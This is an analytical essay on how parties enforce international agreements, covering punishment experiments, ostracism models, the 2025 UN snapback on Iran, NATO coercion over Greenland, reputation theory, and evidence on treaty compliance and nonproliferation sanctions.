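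Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter got less encouraging results when they ran the same ten-round game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, also from 2008. In some cities, players often punished those who had contributed more than they had themselves. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 of the 20 units in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. Players punished cooperators more often where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of cheating on taxes or fares.

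In *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games*, another 2008 study, Nikos Nikiforakis let punished players retaliate. They did so after roughly a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups without any punishment. Most of the experiments with favourable results had protected punishers from retaliation, for example by hiding who had imposed the penalty.

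More recent work suggests that no pattern of enforcement is universal. Otto used ethnographic records from 128 preindustrial societies and survey data from 272 regions in 46 countries. Revenge was more common where people believed that an insult or injury damages the victim's honour, and in cultures more oriented towards the long term. Societies relied more on reputation where people felt moral obligations mainly towards their own group. These data show how practices vary with beliefs but do not measure how much cooperation each practice produces.

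Hajikhameneh and Rubin tested what happens when investors cannot be sure whether they were cheated. In each round, an investor could entrust money to an agent, who either split the proceeds or kept everything. Even if the agent split the proceeds, the investor had a 0, 5, 10 or 30 percent chance of receiving nothing, depending on the session. An investor who received nothing could give the agent a permanent bad reputation, for free in some sessions and for a fee in others. No investor met the same agent twice.

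A 5 percent chance of bad luck did not reduce the players' total earnings compared with no bad luck. Although bad luck destroyed some money, investors were more willing to trade with agents who had a bad reputation, presumably because some of them might have been honest. At 30 percent, earnings fell. Investors' tolerance kept trade going but also made a bad reputation a milder punishment.

Governments and companies have more rounds ahead of them than students in a one-hour session, which favours punishment, but the other differences discourage it. Those they punish can usually retaliate, so Nikiforakis's experiment resembles their situation more closely than the ones in which punishers were safe. Punishing usually costs them more than a third of the damage it does, and some defectors are too strong for any one party to hurt. They also need approval from a cabinet or a board, while a student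 can simply spend a few coins in anger. The experiments show that the desire to punish cheats is common and strong enough to overcome small costs, but not that it would overcome the loss of a major export market.

### Expelling the defector

One remedy is a punishment that does the punishers little harm. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) introduces one, ostracism, with a parable about a tribe that resolves to drive out anyone who skips the hunt. A strong hunter called Uurguu skips it and points out that everyone will have more meat tomorrow if he stays, but the tribe expels him immediately.

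In the model, members vote before each round on whom to exclude for that round, and a single vote is enough to exclude someone. They vote against anyone who defected in the previous round and anyone who failed to vote against a defector when they should have. A member has to lose more by being excluded than by cooperating. In the five-party example, an excluded party would have to lose more than 1 per round compared with staying in a group where nobody pays.

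Suppose the five parties play exactly ten rounds. Nobody pays in the tenth, so the members net 0 whether there are five of them or four, and they lose nothing by excluding a defector. The threat of exclusion from the tenth round is therefore credible and deters defection in the ninth. In earlier rounds, each remaining member loses 0.6 when a party is excluded, because that party no longer pays. But a member that withholds its vote to avoid this loss cannot prevent the exclusion, because the others still vote for it, and the member is then excluded too. Cooperation lasts through the ninth round, even though a known end date would normally prevent it from the start.

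This result has the same gap as the folk theorem. No member gains by being lenient alone, but in the early rounds the four would each be 0.6 better off if they all agreed to forgive, as Uurguu proposed. The model doesn't explain why they would refuse, except in the last round, when exclusion leaves the others no worse off.

It also assumes that voting to exclude someone has no direct cost. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen acknowledge that even a small cost, such as a tax to pay for a prison, would stop members from punishing in the last round, and cooperation would then unravel. A slight satisfaction from punishing wrongdoers, which they call "a little morality", is enough to prevent this. The laboratory evidence makes it quite plausible that individuals feel such satisfaction.

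Exclusion fails if the defector still receives the agreement's benefits from outside it. A country expelled from a climate treaty, for example, still benefits from the members' emission cuts. Rival firms, by contrast, would often like to see a competitor gone, so the difficulty is stopping them from expelling one that has done nothing wrong.

The threat of exclusion can also enforce bad rules. In one example, six players follow a harmful custom in the first of two rounds because the others would exclude anyone who dropped it. Each ends up with 125 but could have had 200 without the custom.

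### Paying for punishment in advance

Another remedy is to set up an enforcer before anyone defects, as taxpayers do when they fund a police force and as members did with Yamagishi's fund. Members pay while they still expect to benefit from deterrence, so they don't have to decide after a breach who will pay for the punishment.

This moves the free-riding problem to an earlier stage, because every member benefits from the enforcer whether or not it contributes. In *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran tested this with an experiment in which players could build a system of sanctions through voluntary effort. The players kept their effort high when it cost little relative to the benefits of cooperation. A shared enforcer makes that condition easier to meet because its cost is spread over all members, but the result leaves open what happens when enforcement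 is expensive.

The enforcer must also be willing to act. International bodies mostly have no resources of their own and depend on member states to carry out their decisions. Roberts found that arms control treaties with many members relied on a few especially interested states to mobilise the others. Only the United States was generally able to do this, but he described its interest as episodic and said that, once interested, it preferred to act alone. In the UN Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions against itself or a friendly state.

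### Penalties fixed beforehand

Parties can instead write the penalty into law, so that applying it no longer requires a new decision. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits its members from selling certain chemicals to states outside the treaty. American nonproliferation laws prescribe sanctions for certain nuclear activities. A government that trades with the target can then say it has no choice but to apply the penalty, which makes the threat more believable.

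A commitment to punish is weaker when it is easier to get out of. Legislatures can amend a law, many sanctions laws allow the president to waive the penalty, and officials who dislike the consequences can avoid finding that a violation took place. But a penalty with no exceptions also applies to parties that broke the rules by accident or were wrongly found to have broken them, so parties that bind themselves more firmly depend more on good verification.

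### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

Automatic triggers go further by making punishment the default. The best-known example is Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme and lifted earlier UN sanctions. Its drafters expected that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, so they had the Council vote on whether to keep the old sanctions lifted rather than on whether to reimpose them.

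Any state taking part in the agreement could notify the Council of significant non-performance by another. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, but could not veto their return. Under this "snapback", a single willing party was enough to restore the old sanctions, whereas new ones would have needed nine votes and no veto.

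France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions by up to six months if Iran restored access for inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

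The snapback worked as its designers intended. Two permanent members opposed the sanctions but could not block them. But the process was automatic only after a government invoked it. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019, a year after the United States left the agreement. The three European governments waited until 2025, a few weeks before their right to use the snapback expired. For six years they faced the choice Iklé described, between punishing a known breach and protecting negotiations that seemed more promising.

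The parties also disagreed about who was entitled to trigger the snapback. When the United States tried in 2020, 13 of the Council's 15 members objected, largely because it had already left the agreement. In 2025, Russia and China argued that the European move was invalid too. They refused to recognise the returned sanctions and treated the whole resolution as having expired on 18 October. A trigger can restore a legal obligation without a vote, but it can't make states comply, and Russia and China were among Iran's most important trading partners.

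The snapback did not restore compliance in the short run. Iran responded by ending the inspection arrangement it had reached in September with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The snapback's longer-term effect is almost impossible to isolate, because Israel and the United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and by the spring of 2026 war had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, on Iran's southern coast.

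### When the likely violator is the main enforcer

All these remedies assume that the parties can do without the defector, at least for a while. That assumption fails if the party most likely to break the agreement is also the one the others rely on to enforce it. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) examines this problem using American pressure on Denmark over Greenland. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress, "One way or the other, we're going to get it", and he refused to rule out military or economic force. Denmark and the United States both belong to NATO, whose members depend on American military power to deter outside attacks.

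In the paper's model, each of the other members decides whether to help enforce the norm against coercing an ally. A member that joins gains from upholding the norm and from helping a partner, but bears an equal share of the total cost. A member that stays out keeps its good relations with the violator but may suffer some embarrassment if many others join. The model has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone enforces and one in which nobody does. Which one occurs depends on whether members expect enough others to join.

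The table uses a simplified version of this model, in which upholding the norm is worth 3 to a member that joins and embarrassment has no effect.

| Total cost of enforcement | Value of staying on good terms with the violator | Other members that must join before one more will |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | No number is enough |

A dominant violator affects both columns because it can retaliate, which makes enforcement more costly, and because members value good relations with it more when it protects them. Members close to Russia have particular reason to worry about losing American support. Enforcement also loses its strongest contributor, which the model does not capture because it divides costs equally.

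The model may still be too optimistic about enforcement, because in it, only the members that enforce the norm benefit from upholding it. But a small NATO member that kept quiet would also be safer if the others successfully defended Denmark. If members that stay out also benefit, joining is attractive only when a member's own participation could decide the outcome or when staying out would be very embarrassing. This is second-order free riding again, and expecting others to join can be a reason to stay out.

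Adl and Williams also had eight language models play the governments in 3,604 simulated games. All eight chose more escalatory actions when the scenario presented American coercion as a real possibility. These results are evidence of how the models respond to such prompts, but only weak evidence of what NATO governments would do.

One way to reach the threshold is for a member to commit first, so that fewer others have to follow. Adl and Williams interpret Denmark's 2025 decision to spend an additional 42 billion kroner (about $6 billion) on defence in the Arctic and North Atlantic as such a commitment. The spending also has an obvious use against Russia, so it is an ambiguous signal of willingness to resist Washington. Denmark separately ordered 16 more F-35 fighter jets from the United States.

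## Whether observers learn from how past defections were met

The other parties may lose more than they recover by punishing a defector, but punishment may still be worthwhile if it discourages others from defecting. This argument assumes that observers see how the parties respond to a defection, infer something lasting about them, expect the same response next time, and hold back when they are tempted to defect themselves. Political scientists call this inference a reputation for resolve, meaning what observers believe about a party's willingness to accept losses in a dispute, based on its past conduct.

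Any of these steps can fail. Someone who watched France, Germany and the United Kingdom wait six years before restoring UN sanctions on Iran could conclude that these countries eventually punish breaches, or that a violator can expect six years without punishment. Observers may also attribute a response to circumstances that won't recur. And a party that fully expects punishment may defect anyway if the gain is large enough.

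If all four steps hold, the benefit can be considerable, because a reputation for enforcement makes observers think a response is more likely. For a defection that gains 10, raising the perceived chance of a response from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the penalty needed for deterrence from 30 to 10.

### The chain-store paradox

Game theory at first seemed to rule out such reputations. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a chain with shops in 20 towns, each with a local business that could open a competing shop. The local businesses decide one after another, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. If one opens a shop, the chain can either share the market or start a price war that hurts both. The chain corresponds to a party that would have to punish defectors from an agreement, and the local businesses to parties that might defect.

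Suppose the chain earns 2 in a town where nobody challenges it, 0 where it yields to a competitor and −1 where it fights. It seems sensible to fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest, since a price war pays for itself if it deters one later challenge.

But in the last town the chain has no later businesses to deter, so it will yield. The twentieth business knows this and opens a shop whatever the chain has done before. Since a price war in the nineteenth town cannot deter the twentieth business, the chain yields in the nineteenth town too. The same reasoning extends back to the first town, so all 20 businesses open shops and the chain never fights. A known end date undermines the threat of punishment here in the same way that it undermines cooperation.

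Selten did not think this was a good prediction of what people would do. He called the conflict between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning "disturbing" and thought explaining human decisions would require a theory of limited rationality.

### How a small doubt restores the threat

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found a solution that keeps the players fully rational. They assumed that challengers see a small chance that the defender prefers fighting to yielding. An ordinary defender then has a reason to imitate one that prefers fighting, because yielding even once would reveal its true preferences to every later challenger.

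Suppose a challenger needs at least a 50 percent chance of no resistance, and there is a 1 percent chance that the defender always fights. The table shows what happens with 20 challengers.

| Challenger | Chance that the defender would fight | Challenger's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 13th | 100% | Stays out |
| 14th | 64% | Stays out |
| 15th | 32% | Challenges |
| 16th, if the defender fought the 15th | 50% | Indifferent |

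The first 14 challengers stay out. When the fifteenth challenges, an ordinary defender fights with a probability of about 31 percent. If the defender fights, the next challenger raises its estimate of the chance that the defender is tough from 1 percent to about 3 percent, which is enough to make that challenger hesitate.

Even a small chance that the defender is tough deters early challengers. If the chance is 10 percent, the first 17 challengers stay out, and if it is 0.1 percent, the first 11 do. With 100 challengers and a 1 percent chance, the first 94 stay out, because deterrence weakens only near the end. Kreps and Wilson note that Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explored many of the same issues in a companion article, using models with more institutional detail.

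However, the solution depends on how observers interpret a failure to fight. Kreps and Wilson assume that challengers treat any such failure as proof that the defender is not tough, and never revise that belief. They admit that this assumption is somewhat arbitrary for early challenges, which never occur in equilibrium. If challengers excused an early failure to fight and continued to stay out, an ordinary defender would rather yield than fight, so its threat to fight would not be credible.

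In a second model in the same article, a single challenger returns repeatedly and also has a reputation to protect. Both sides may then keep fighting, each hoping the other gives up first, even if both are almost certain to lose in the short run. A government that has broken an agreement is often in this position, since backing down could invite further demands.

### Reputation building in the laboratory

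Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, tested the theory on students at Princeton University. Each defender faced either four or eight challengers in turn, and each challenger saw how the defender had treated the earlier ones. Defenders earned 300 points when nobody challenged them. Ordinary defenders earned 160 if they yielded to a challenge and 70 if they fought. One defender in three was a tough type that earned more by fighting. Challengers knew these odds but not which type they faced. The students played the sequence four times for money.

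In theory, an ordinary defender who faces eight challengers should always fight the first three, so those three should stay out. A reputation for fighting is worth less with only four challengers, so defenders should yield more often, and about 36 percent of challengers should test a defender who has not yet yielded.

The students behaved differently at the start. More than 80 percent of the first challengers in the four-challenger game went ahead, and the rate was similarly high with eight. Most ordinary defenders yielded to them. Ordinary defenders facing eight challengers fought the first one 24 percentage points less often than those facing four, although they had more to gain from a tough reputation.

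From the third challenger on, reputations worked much as they do in the theory. Challengers tended to leave a defender alone if it had never yielded, but most challenged one that had. Ordinary defenders who fought the first challenger earned less in that round but more in later ones. In a separate experiment with one challenger, ordinary defenders chose to fight only 8 percent of the time, so the students in the main experiment were probably not fighting for its own sake.

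Nearly half of the ordinary defenders never tried to build a reputation. Several said afterwards that they had chosen 160 points over 70 each time without considering how later challengers would react. Others kept fighting after it had stopped being profitable, up to the second-to-last challenger. Practice helped somewhat, but in their fourth game, ordinary defenders with eight challengers still yielded to the first about half the time.

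The experiment is good evidence that people learn from a defender's record when they can see all of it and the stakes are the same in every case. Tingley and Walter warn against applying the results directly to state leaders, who rarely have such clear information. If governments behave similarly, the members of a new agreement should expect breaches early, before any member has had a chance to show how it responds.

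### When observers have to find out

In both the theory and the experiment, challengers see the defender's record for free. Berger and De Silva's *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (2021) examines what happens when they have to pay for it. In the model, members of a large population meet at random, and one owns something of value v that the other can try to take. If the owner yields, the taker gains v, and if the owner fights, both lose c. Before deciding, a potential taker can pay a small fee to check the owner's reputation.

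If people must pay even a small fee to find out whether a particular owner fights, nobody needs to pay it when all owners fight. But once nobody checks, a reputation for fighting no longer protects an owner. Berger and De Silva show that the only single population state that passes the usual test of evolutionary stability is one in which everybody takes from others and yields when others take from them.

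Deterrence can still survive if a check reveals only the owner's last response. Owners then do best either to fight every time or never to fight. As long as the population contains both kinds, checking is worth the fee, and checking rewards owners who fight. The number who fight grows until people stop taking altogether, and checking dies out. A population in which nearly everyone takes at the start never reaches this point.

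If a check instead reveals how often an owner has fought across many encounters, deterrence fails. A potential taker should leave alone any owner who fights more than v/(v + c) of the time, which is half the time if v and c are equal. Owners gain nothing by fighting more often than this, so they all settle near the threshold. Because owners then hardly differ, checking is no longer worthwhile and people stop doing it. Eventually everyone takes and yields. In Berger and De Silva's simulations, deterrence also became less likely as challengers received more information.

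Agreements between states have few members, whose responses to a breach are often front-page news, so this collapse is unlikely to happen in the same way. The incentive behind it is more relevant to states. A government can ignore an inconvenient breach with little damage to its reputation if observers judge it by its average response over decades, but not if they judge it mainly by its latest one.

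### Doubts from the diplomatic record

Governments have fought for their reputations. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, cite a 1965 Defense Department memo in which protecting America's reputation made up 70 percent of the case for staying in Vietnam. Scholars dispute whether foreign leaders draw the inferences that such policies are meant to influence. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), a statistical study by the same two political scientists, begins with the work of three prominent sceptics.

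Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders did not use American conduct in peripheral regions to predict what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. Daryl Press studied Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American policymakers during the Cold War, and found no evidence that they judged whether an opponent would stand firm by whether it had backed down before. They looked at the balance of power and the interests at stake in the current crisis.

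Jonathan Mercer argued from psychology that leaders explain an adversary's behaviour differently depending on whether they like it. They attribute an adversary's standing firm to its character and expect it to do so again, but attribute its backing down to circumstances. A state could then gain a reputation among its adversaries for resolve but not for lacking it. This contradicts Kreps and Wilson's assumption that yielding once reveals weakness.

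If the sceptics are right, punishing a minor defector to deter others is largely a waste. A government tempted to break an agreement would consider how strong the other parties are and how much its breach would hurt them, and would pay little attention to how they responded to the last breach.

### What two centuries of disputes show

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested whether a country that had yielded in a dispute was more likely to face a new challenge. Their dataset contained 2,332 militarized incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. They counted only disputes that the other country started, because a government that has backed down may pick a fight to repair its image. In 1975, for example, shortly after the Vietnam War, the Ford administration responded with force when Cambodia seized an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*.

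Some disputes have outcomes with no obvious lesson. Egypt lost the 1973 war against Israel militarily but showed great resolve by fighting a stronger opponent. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore concentrated on two clear cases, giving a country a bad reputation if it yielded without using force and a good one if it used force and won. They gave each reputation its full weight in the following year, then reduced that weight by a tenth of its original value each year until it reached zero.

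A country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Part of this difference arose because some countries get into more disputes of every kind. The risk was still more than twice as high after accounting for the number of recent disputes, military capabilities, alliances, democracy and distance. The table shows how the risk varied.

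| What the country did the year before | New challenge | Risk compared with a country that had not done so for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Yielded | From any country | More than 2 times |
| Yielded | From countries other than the one it yielded to | About 1.6 times |
| Yielded over territory | Over territory | More than 15 times |
| Yielded over something else | Over territory | No statistically significant difference |
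| Fought and won | From any country | About two-thirds |

The second row matters most for general deterrence because it concerns observers. They were about 60 percent more likely to challenge a country after seeing it yield to another country. The larger figure for all challengers includes countries that had won a concession and then challenged the same country again.

The difference between territory and other issues suggests that observers draw fairly narrow lessons. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found a similar pattern for disputes over a country's form of government, but not for disputes over policy. A change of leader did not erase a bad reputation.

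The effect on the overall risk of a challenge was smaller than that of many traditional measures of power, and far smaller than that of being close neighbours. It was slightly larger than the difference in risk between a pair of full democracies and a pair that includes a full autocracy. The benefit of fighting and winning is also less certain than the penalty for yielding, because the benefit appears only after accounting for how many disputes a country has had.

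These multiples apply to small risks, since most pairs of countries have no militarized dispute in most years. Most of the disputes also had nothing to do with punishing a breach of an agreement. A country that yields to a threat, like one that lets a defection pass, accepts a loss to avoid a confrontation, but other governments may not draw the same lesson from both.

### Why crisis records can miss the effect

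Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the sceptics looked for the effects of reputation at the wrong time. When a crisis begins, the challenger has already decided that its opponent is worth challenging. Its leaders then concentrate on new information, such as troop movements and diplomatic messages. They already knew about the opponent's past conduct, so if it made them more confident, it did so before the crisis.

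They also argue that power and interests are not an alternative explanation to reputation. When a country backs down, others learn that it cares little about the issue or finds fighting very costly. Years later, leaders of other countries may say only that it has no vital interest at stake, without mentioning that it backed down before. A historian who searches for references to past behaviour would find none, even though it shaped the leaders' assessment.

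Challengers may also demand more from a country with a weak reputation and less from one with a strong reputation. Because countries are more likely to resist larger demands, comparing who gives way in crises can make reputation appear less important than it is. This reasoning is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because it can explain why historians find no trace of reputation in the records of a crisis.

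### The Falklands in 1982

Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands illustrates this argument. Argentina had claimed the islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, for decades, and Britain had been unwilling to force the islanders to accept a transfer to Argentina. When Argentina's military junta decided to invade, it was confident that Britain would not fight to get the islands back.

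Its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, based this judgement on earlier cases. He believed that Britain had preferred negotiation to force over colonial questions ever since the Suez crisis of 1956, and he expected it to do so again. The most recent example was Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, where he thought Britain had abandoned 600,000 of its subjects.

The inference was wrong, which shows that observers can learn from past responses and still make a bad prediction. Argentina had correctly observed a pattern in British conduct but assumed the Falklands were just another colony. Britain did not see them that way and sent a naval task force, which retook the islands in June.

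The invasion also shows why military strength doesn't deter on its own. Britain could impose a heavy loss, but the junta thought a forceful response was so unlikely that the size of the loss hardly mattered. Most studies agree that the junta also wanted to distract Argentines from problems at home. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accept this, but they think the invasion would have been unlikely if the junta had not underestimated British resolve.

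The discussion of Suez and Rhodesia took place before the invasion. While the task force was on its way, Argentine representatives kept insisting that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, but no longer cited the earlier cases. A study limited to those weeks would find no direct evidence that reputation mattered.

It is harder to tell what anyone learned from the British victory in the Falklands. Argentina has not invaded again, but its military rule ended in 1983 and Britain has kept a much stronger garrison on the islands. Either could explain the peace without any change in Britain's reputation. The case is much better evidence that earlier concessions encouraged the invasion than that fighting back prevented later challenges.

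### What the dispute data cannot rule out

A government may yield because it is close to collapse or because its army has deteriorated, and others may challenge it for the same reason. In one test, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared the same pair of countries over time, which controls for lasting differences between pairs but not for a weakness that developed shortly before the country yielded and that standard measures of capability miss. Challengers could then be reacting to the country's present power, as Press argues, without having learned anything from the concession.

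General weakness is a difficult explanation to square with the results on territory. A country that yields because it is generally weak should attract more territorial claims whatever issue it yielded on, but countries that had yielded on other issues did not face significantly more of them. Weakness on one border could still produce the pattern, as could a long rivalry in which the same neighbour keeps making new claims.

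The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objects in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that the study never measures what anyone believed. It shows only that countries that do well in disputes face fewer later. Interpreting this as an effect of reputation requires assuming that observers drew roughly the same lesson from each outcome, although even the participants often disagree about who won.

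Survey experiments avoid both problems by assigning past conduct at random and asking people what they expect. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth used one scenario about two unnamed countries and a much more detailed one about a conflict between the United States and Iran. Respondents who read that a country had stood firm in an earlier crisis considered it much more likely to stand firm in the current one than did those who read that it had backed down.

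This held even when a different leader had been in charge, though the effect was about a third smaller than when the same leader was still in power. Leaders' own records mattered more when they had more influence over foreign policy. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data, by contrast, changing leaders made no detectable difference, but a reduction of about a third may be hard to detect in historical records.

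The experiments show that people readily draw such inferences when a researcher has just told them about the past crisis, but they don't show that a government would risk war based on such an inference when its intelligence reports and its own hopes conflict. Sceptics such as Mercer are mainly concerned with how leaders interpret an adversary they already distrust, which a hypothetical scenario can only partly reproduce.

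In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), Robert Jervis, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler reviewed a new group of books. They described the books as an important step towards consensus that reputation matters, with a better understanding of when it does. They also thought the research still focused too much on reputations for resolve and too little on other reputations and the psychology of observers. Yarhi-Milo was not a neutral judge, but the criticism also applies to her own work with Weisiger.

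### When fighting lowers expected resolve

A party can also show resolve in one respect and reveal a lack of it in another. Pfundstein Chamberlain distinguishes between willingness to start military action, to keep bearing its costs, and to inflict heavy violence on the opponent. She found that from 1945 to 2007 the United States always carried out the threats it made in crises to force another state to change its behaviour. Yet since the end of the Cold War, such threats have failed more often than not.

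Saddam Hussein's decision to resist the United States in 2003 shows how observers can learn from a state's past responses. According to Pfundstein Chamberlain, he believed the Americans would attack but doubted they would accept the losses required to overthrow him. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo trace this doubt to the US withdrawal from Lebanon after the deaths of marines in 1983, its decision to stop short of Baghdad in 1991 and its withdrawal from Somalia after 1993.

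The two sides of the debate draw different conclusions from this case, but both accept that he used the American record. He expected a response and thought he could survive it. Iklé identified this problem in arms control, where a violator may hope to absorb the reaction. Enforcement deters only if observers believe the other parties will keep responding until the defector has lost its gain.

Schwartz, in *Dovish Reputation Theory*, argues that fighting can lower foreign governments' estimate of a country's resolve. A costly war may leave the public tired of fighting, which makes the country less willing to fight again, and foreign governments can observe this. Schwartz tested the argument with survey experiments on the public and on British members of parliament, statistics on party manifestos and interstate disputes, and case studies of the First World War and the first Iraq war.

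He found that backing down damages a reputation for resolve, other things being equal. But fighting can damage it too if signs of war-weariness appear, and this damage can equal or exceed the benefit of not having backed down. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results are compatible with this, because they counted only wars and disputes that a country won as evidence of resolve, and many of the most exhausting wars end in defeat or stalemate.

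The same could happen with sanctions or a trade war. If a government imposes tariffs on a defector and its own exporters protest, other parties may conclude that it won't impose them again. A milder punishment that the enforcer can keep up for years may do more for its reputation than a severe one it has to abandon after a few months.

### Separate reputations for separate agreements

Much writing on international law assumes that breaking any agreement damages a state's standing in all of them. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, point out that a state often keeps some agreements much more reliably than others, and that its partners would be foolish to ignore this. In their example, a teenager who has always been reliable in his paid work for a neighbour fails to build a website he promised. The neighbour would reasonably stop trusting him with programming,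 but could still have him look after the house and pets as planned.

In one theory, the cost of keeping an agreement fluctuates, and a state defects when the cost exceeds the benefit. Others should then trust the state less only on agreements exposed to similar changes in cost and which it values no more than the one it broke.

Suppose a state belongs to one agreement worth 10 to it each year and another worth 3. If the yearly burden of complying with each rises to 5, the state keeps the more valuable agreement and breaks the other. That breach gives its partners in the more valuable agreement little new reason to worry. But if the state breaks the agreement worth 10 because the burden of complying with it has risen to 12, partners in the less valuable one should expect a breach too, provided that the same pressures affect both.

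States sometimes retaliate in an unrelated area, which can look like the effect of a general reputation. Downs and Jones distinguish the two by where cooperation falls. Governments that have lost trust in a state reduce cooperation where its next breach would hurt them most, while governments that want to coerce it reduce cooperation where this would hurt the defector most. The United States threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization over human rights, but not because it expected a country with a poor human rights record to break trade rules. It did not threaten to exclude China from environmental or arms agreements at the same time.

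Downs and Jones write about reputations for keeping agreements, but similar reasoning applies to reputations for enforcing them. Consistent with this, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that concessions over other issues did not significantly encourage territorial challenges. A country that ignores a minor breach of a fishing treaty reveals little about whether it would defend an ally, because it has much more at stake in the alliance. If it accepted heavy losses to enforce the fishing treaty, others would have more reason to expect it to defend the ally too, as long as it could bear the losses that would involve.

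## What treaties and other agreements show

Real agreements rarely offer a clean test of enforcement. When deterrence works, there are no breaches to count. Governments also mostly join agreements they already intend to keep, so the parties differ from other governments even before they sign.

Suppose 100 countries consider a treaty against dumping waste at sea. Sixty of them have a 95 percent chance of not dumping, with or without a treaty, and the other 40 have a 30 percent chance. If only the 60 sign, about 95 percent of members don't dump, compared with about 30 percent of outsiders. The treaty hasn't changed any country's behavior, so the difference is what social scientists call a selection effect.

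A dispute about the International Monetary Fund shows how hard it is to separate the effect of an obligation from differences between the governments that accept it and those that don't. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted an IMF obligation not to restrict certain foreign payments mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the difference between these governments and others reflected which ones had accepted the obligation. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had accepted it with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect. But in a passage quoted in *No False Promises*, by Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, they agreed that treaties should also screen out governments that don't expect to comply.

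Comparing treaties with and without penalties raises the same problem. In *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015) note that few treaties have formal enforcement. Governments may leave it out when little is at stake. If they break those treaties more often, the reason could be the low stakes rather than the lack of penalties.

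### Help or punishment

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the main case for the managerial view of treaty breaches, and against relying on punishment, in their 1993 article *On Compliance*. They argued that governments generally tend to keep their agreements because negotiators adjust a treaty to its signatories' interests, officials then build routines around it, and reconsidering every obligation every year would take too much effort. They attributed breaches to vague wording, limited capacity and the time that large social and economic changes take. Sanctions are expensive and rare, and powerful states mostly impose them on weak ones. The Chayeses preferred reporting, technical help, dispute settlement and persistent questioning of governments that fall short.

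George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted in 1996 that compliance was generally high, but they argued that this was because most treaties are shallow. A shallow treaty requires governments to do little that they would not have done without it. Governments would be more tempted to break a deeper treaty, they argued, so it would need heavier penalties.

Compliance rates cannot settle whether enforcement deters later defection, as a simple example shows. Suppose a treaty requires each country to cut a pollutant by x percent, which costs the country x²/4, and a country that cheats saves that full cost. If cheating has a 50% chance of drawing a response that takes away the saving and adds a penalty, the penalty must be at least as large as the saving to deter cheating.

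| Largest penalty the parties would impose | Deepest cut that the penalty can protect | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Full |
| 4 | 4% | Full |
| 25 | 10% | Full |
| 100 | 20% | Full |

If negotiators never ask for more than they can enforce, all four treaties will show perfect compliance. Someone comparing the treaties by compliance would then conclude that penalties make no difference, even though a 20 percent cut needs a penalty 100 times as large as a 2 percent cut.

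Both sides can cite the rules against oil pollution from ships as evidence. Tanker crews widely ignored early limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea. Later rules required tankers to carry equipment that reduces discharges, and Ronald Mitchell found in the 1990s that almost all of them did. Inspectors can see the equipment in port, which fits the Chayeses' emphasis on transparency. But port authorities could also detain a ship that lacked it, and a detained tanker loses money every day, so the threat of punishment may also explain why tankers complied.

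Members of the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined the two approaches in dealing with Russia. Russia announced in 1995 that it could not meet the deadline for ending production. Other members offered money to close the factories but also restricted Russian exports of the chemicals, and production ended around 2000. Russia's incapacity was a real obstacle, so a penalty alone would probably have achieved little. The Chayeses are most convincing about governments that cannot comply, and Downs and his colleagues about governments that can comply but would gain from breaking the agreement. There will be more governments of both kinds when an agreement is harder to keep.

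### Sanctions against nuclear programmes

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller examined whether American sanctions had kept countries from seeking nuclear weapons. The sanctions that the United States imposed had a poor record. Miller later expanded the work into a book. According to a discussion of the book by Saunders, Coe and colleagues in *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), sanctions against programmes already under way succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases. Failures included South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and North Korea from 2002.

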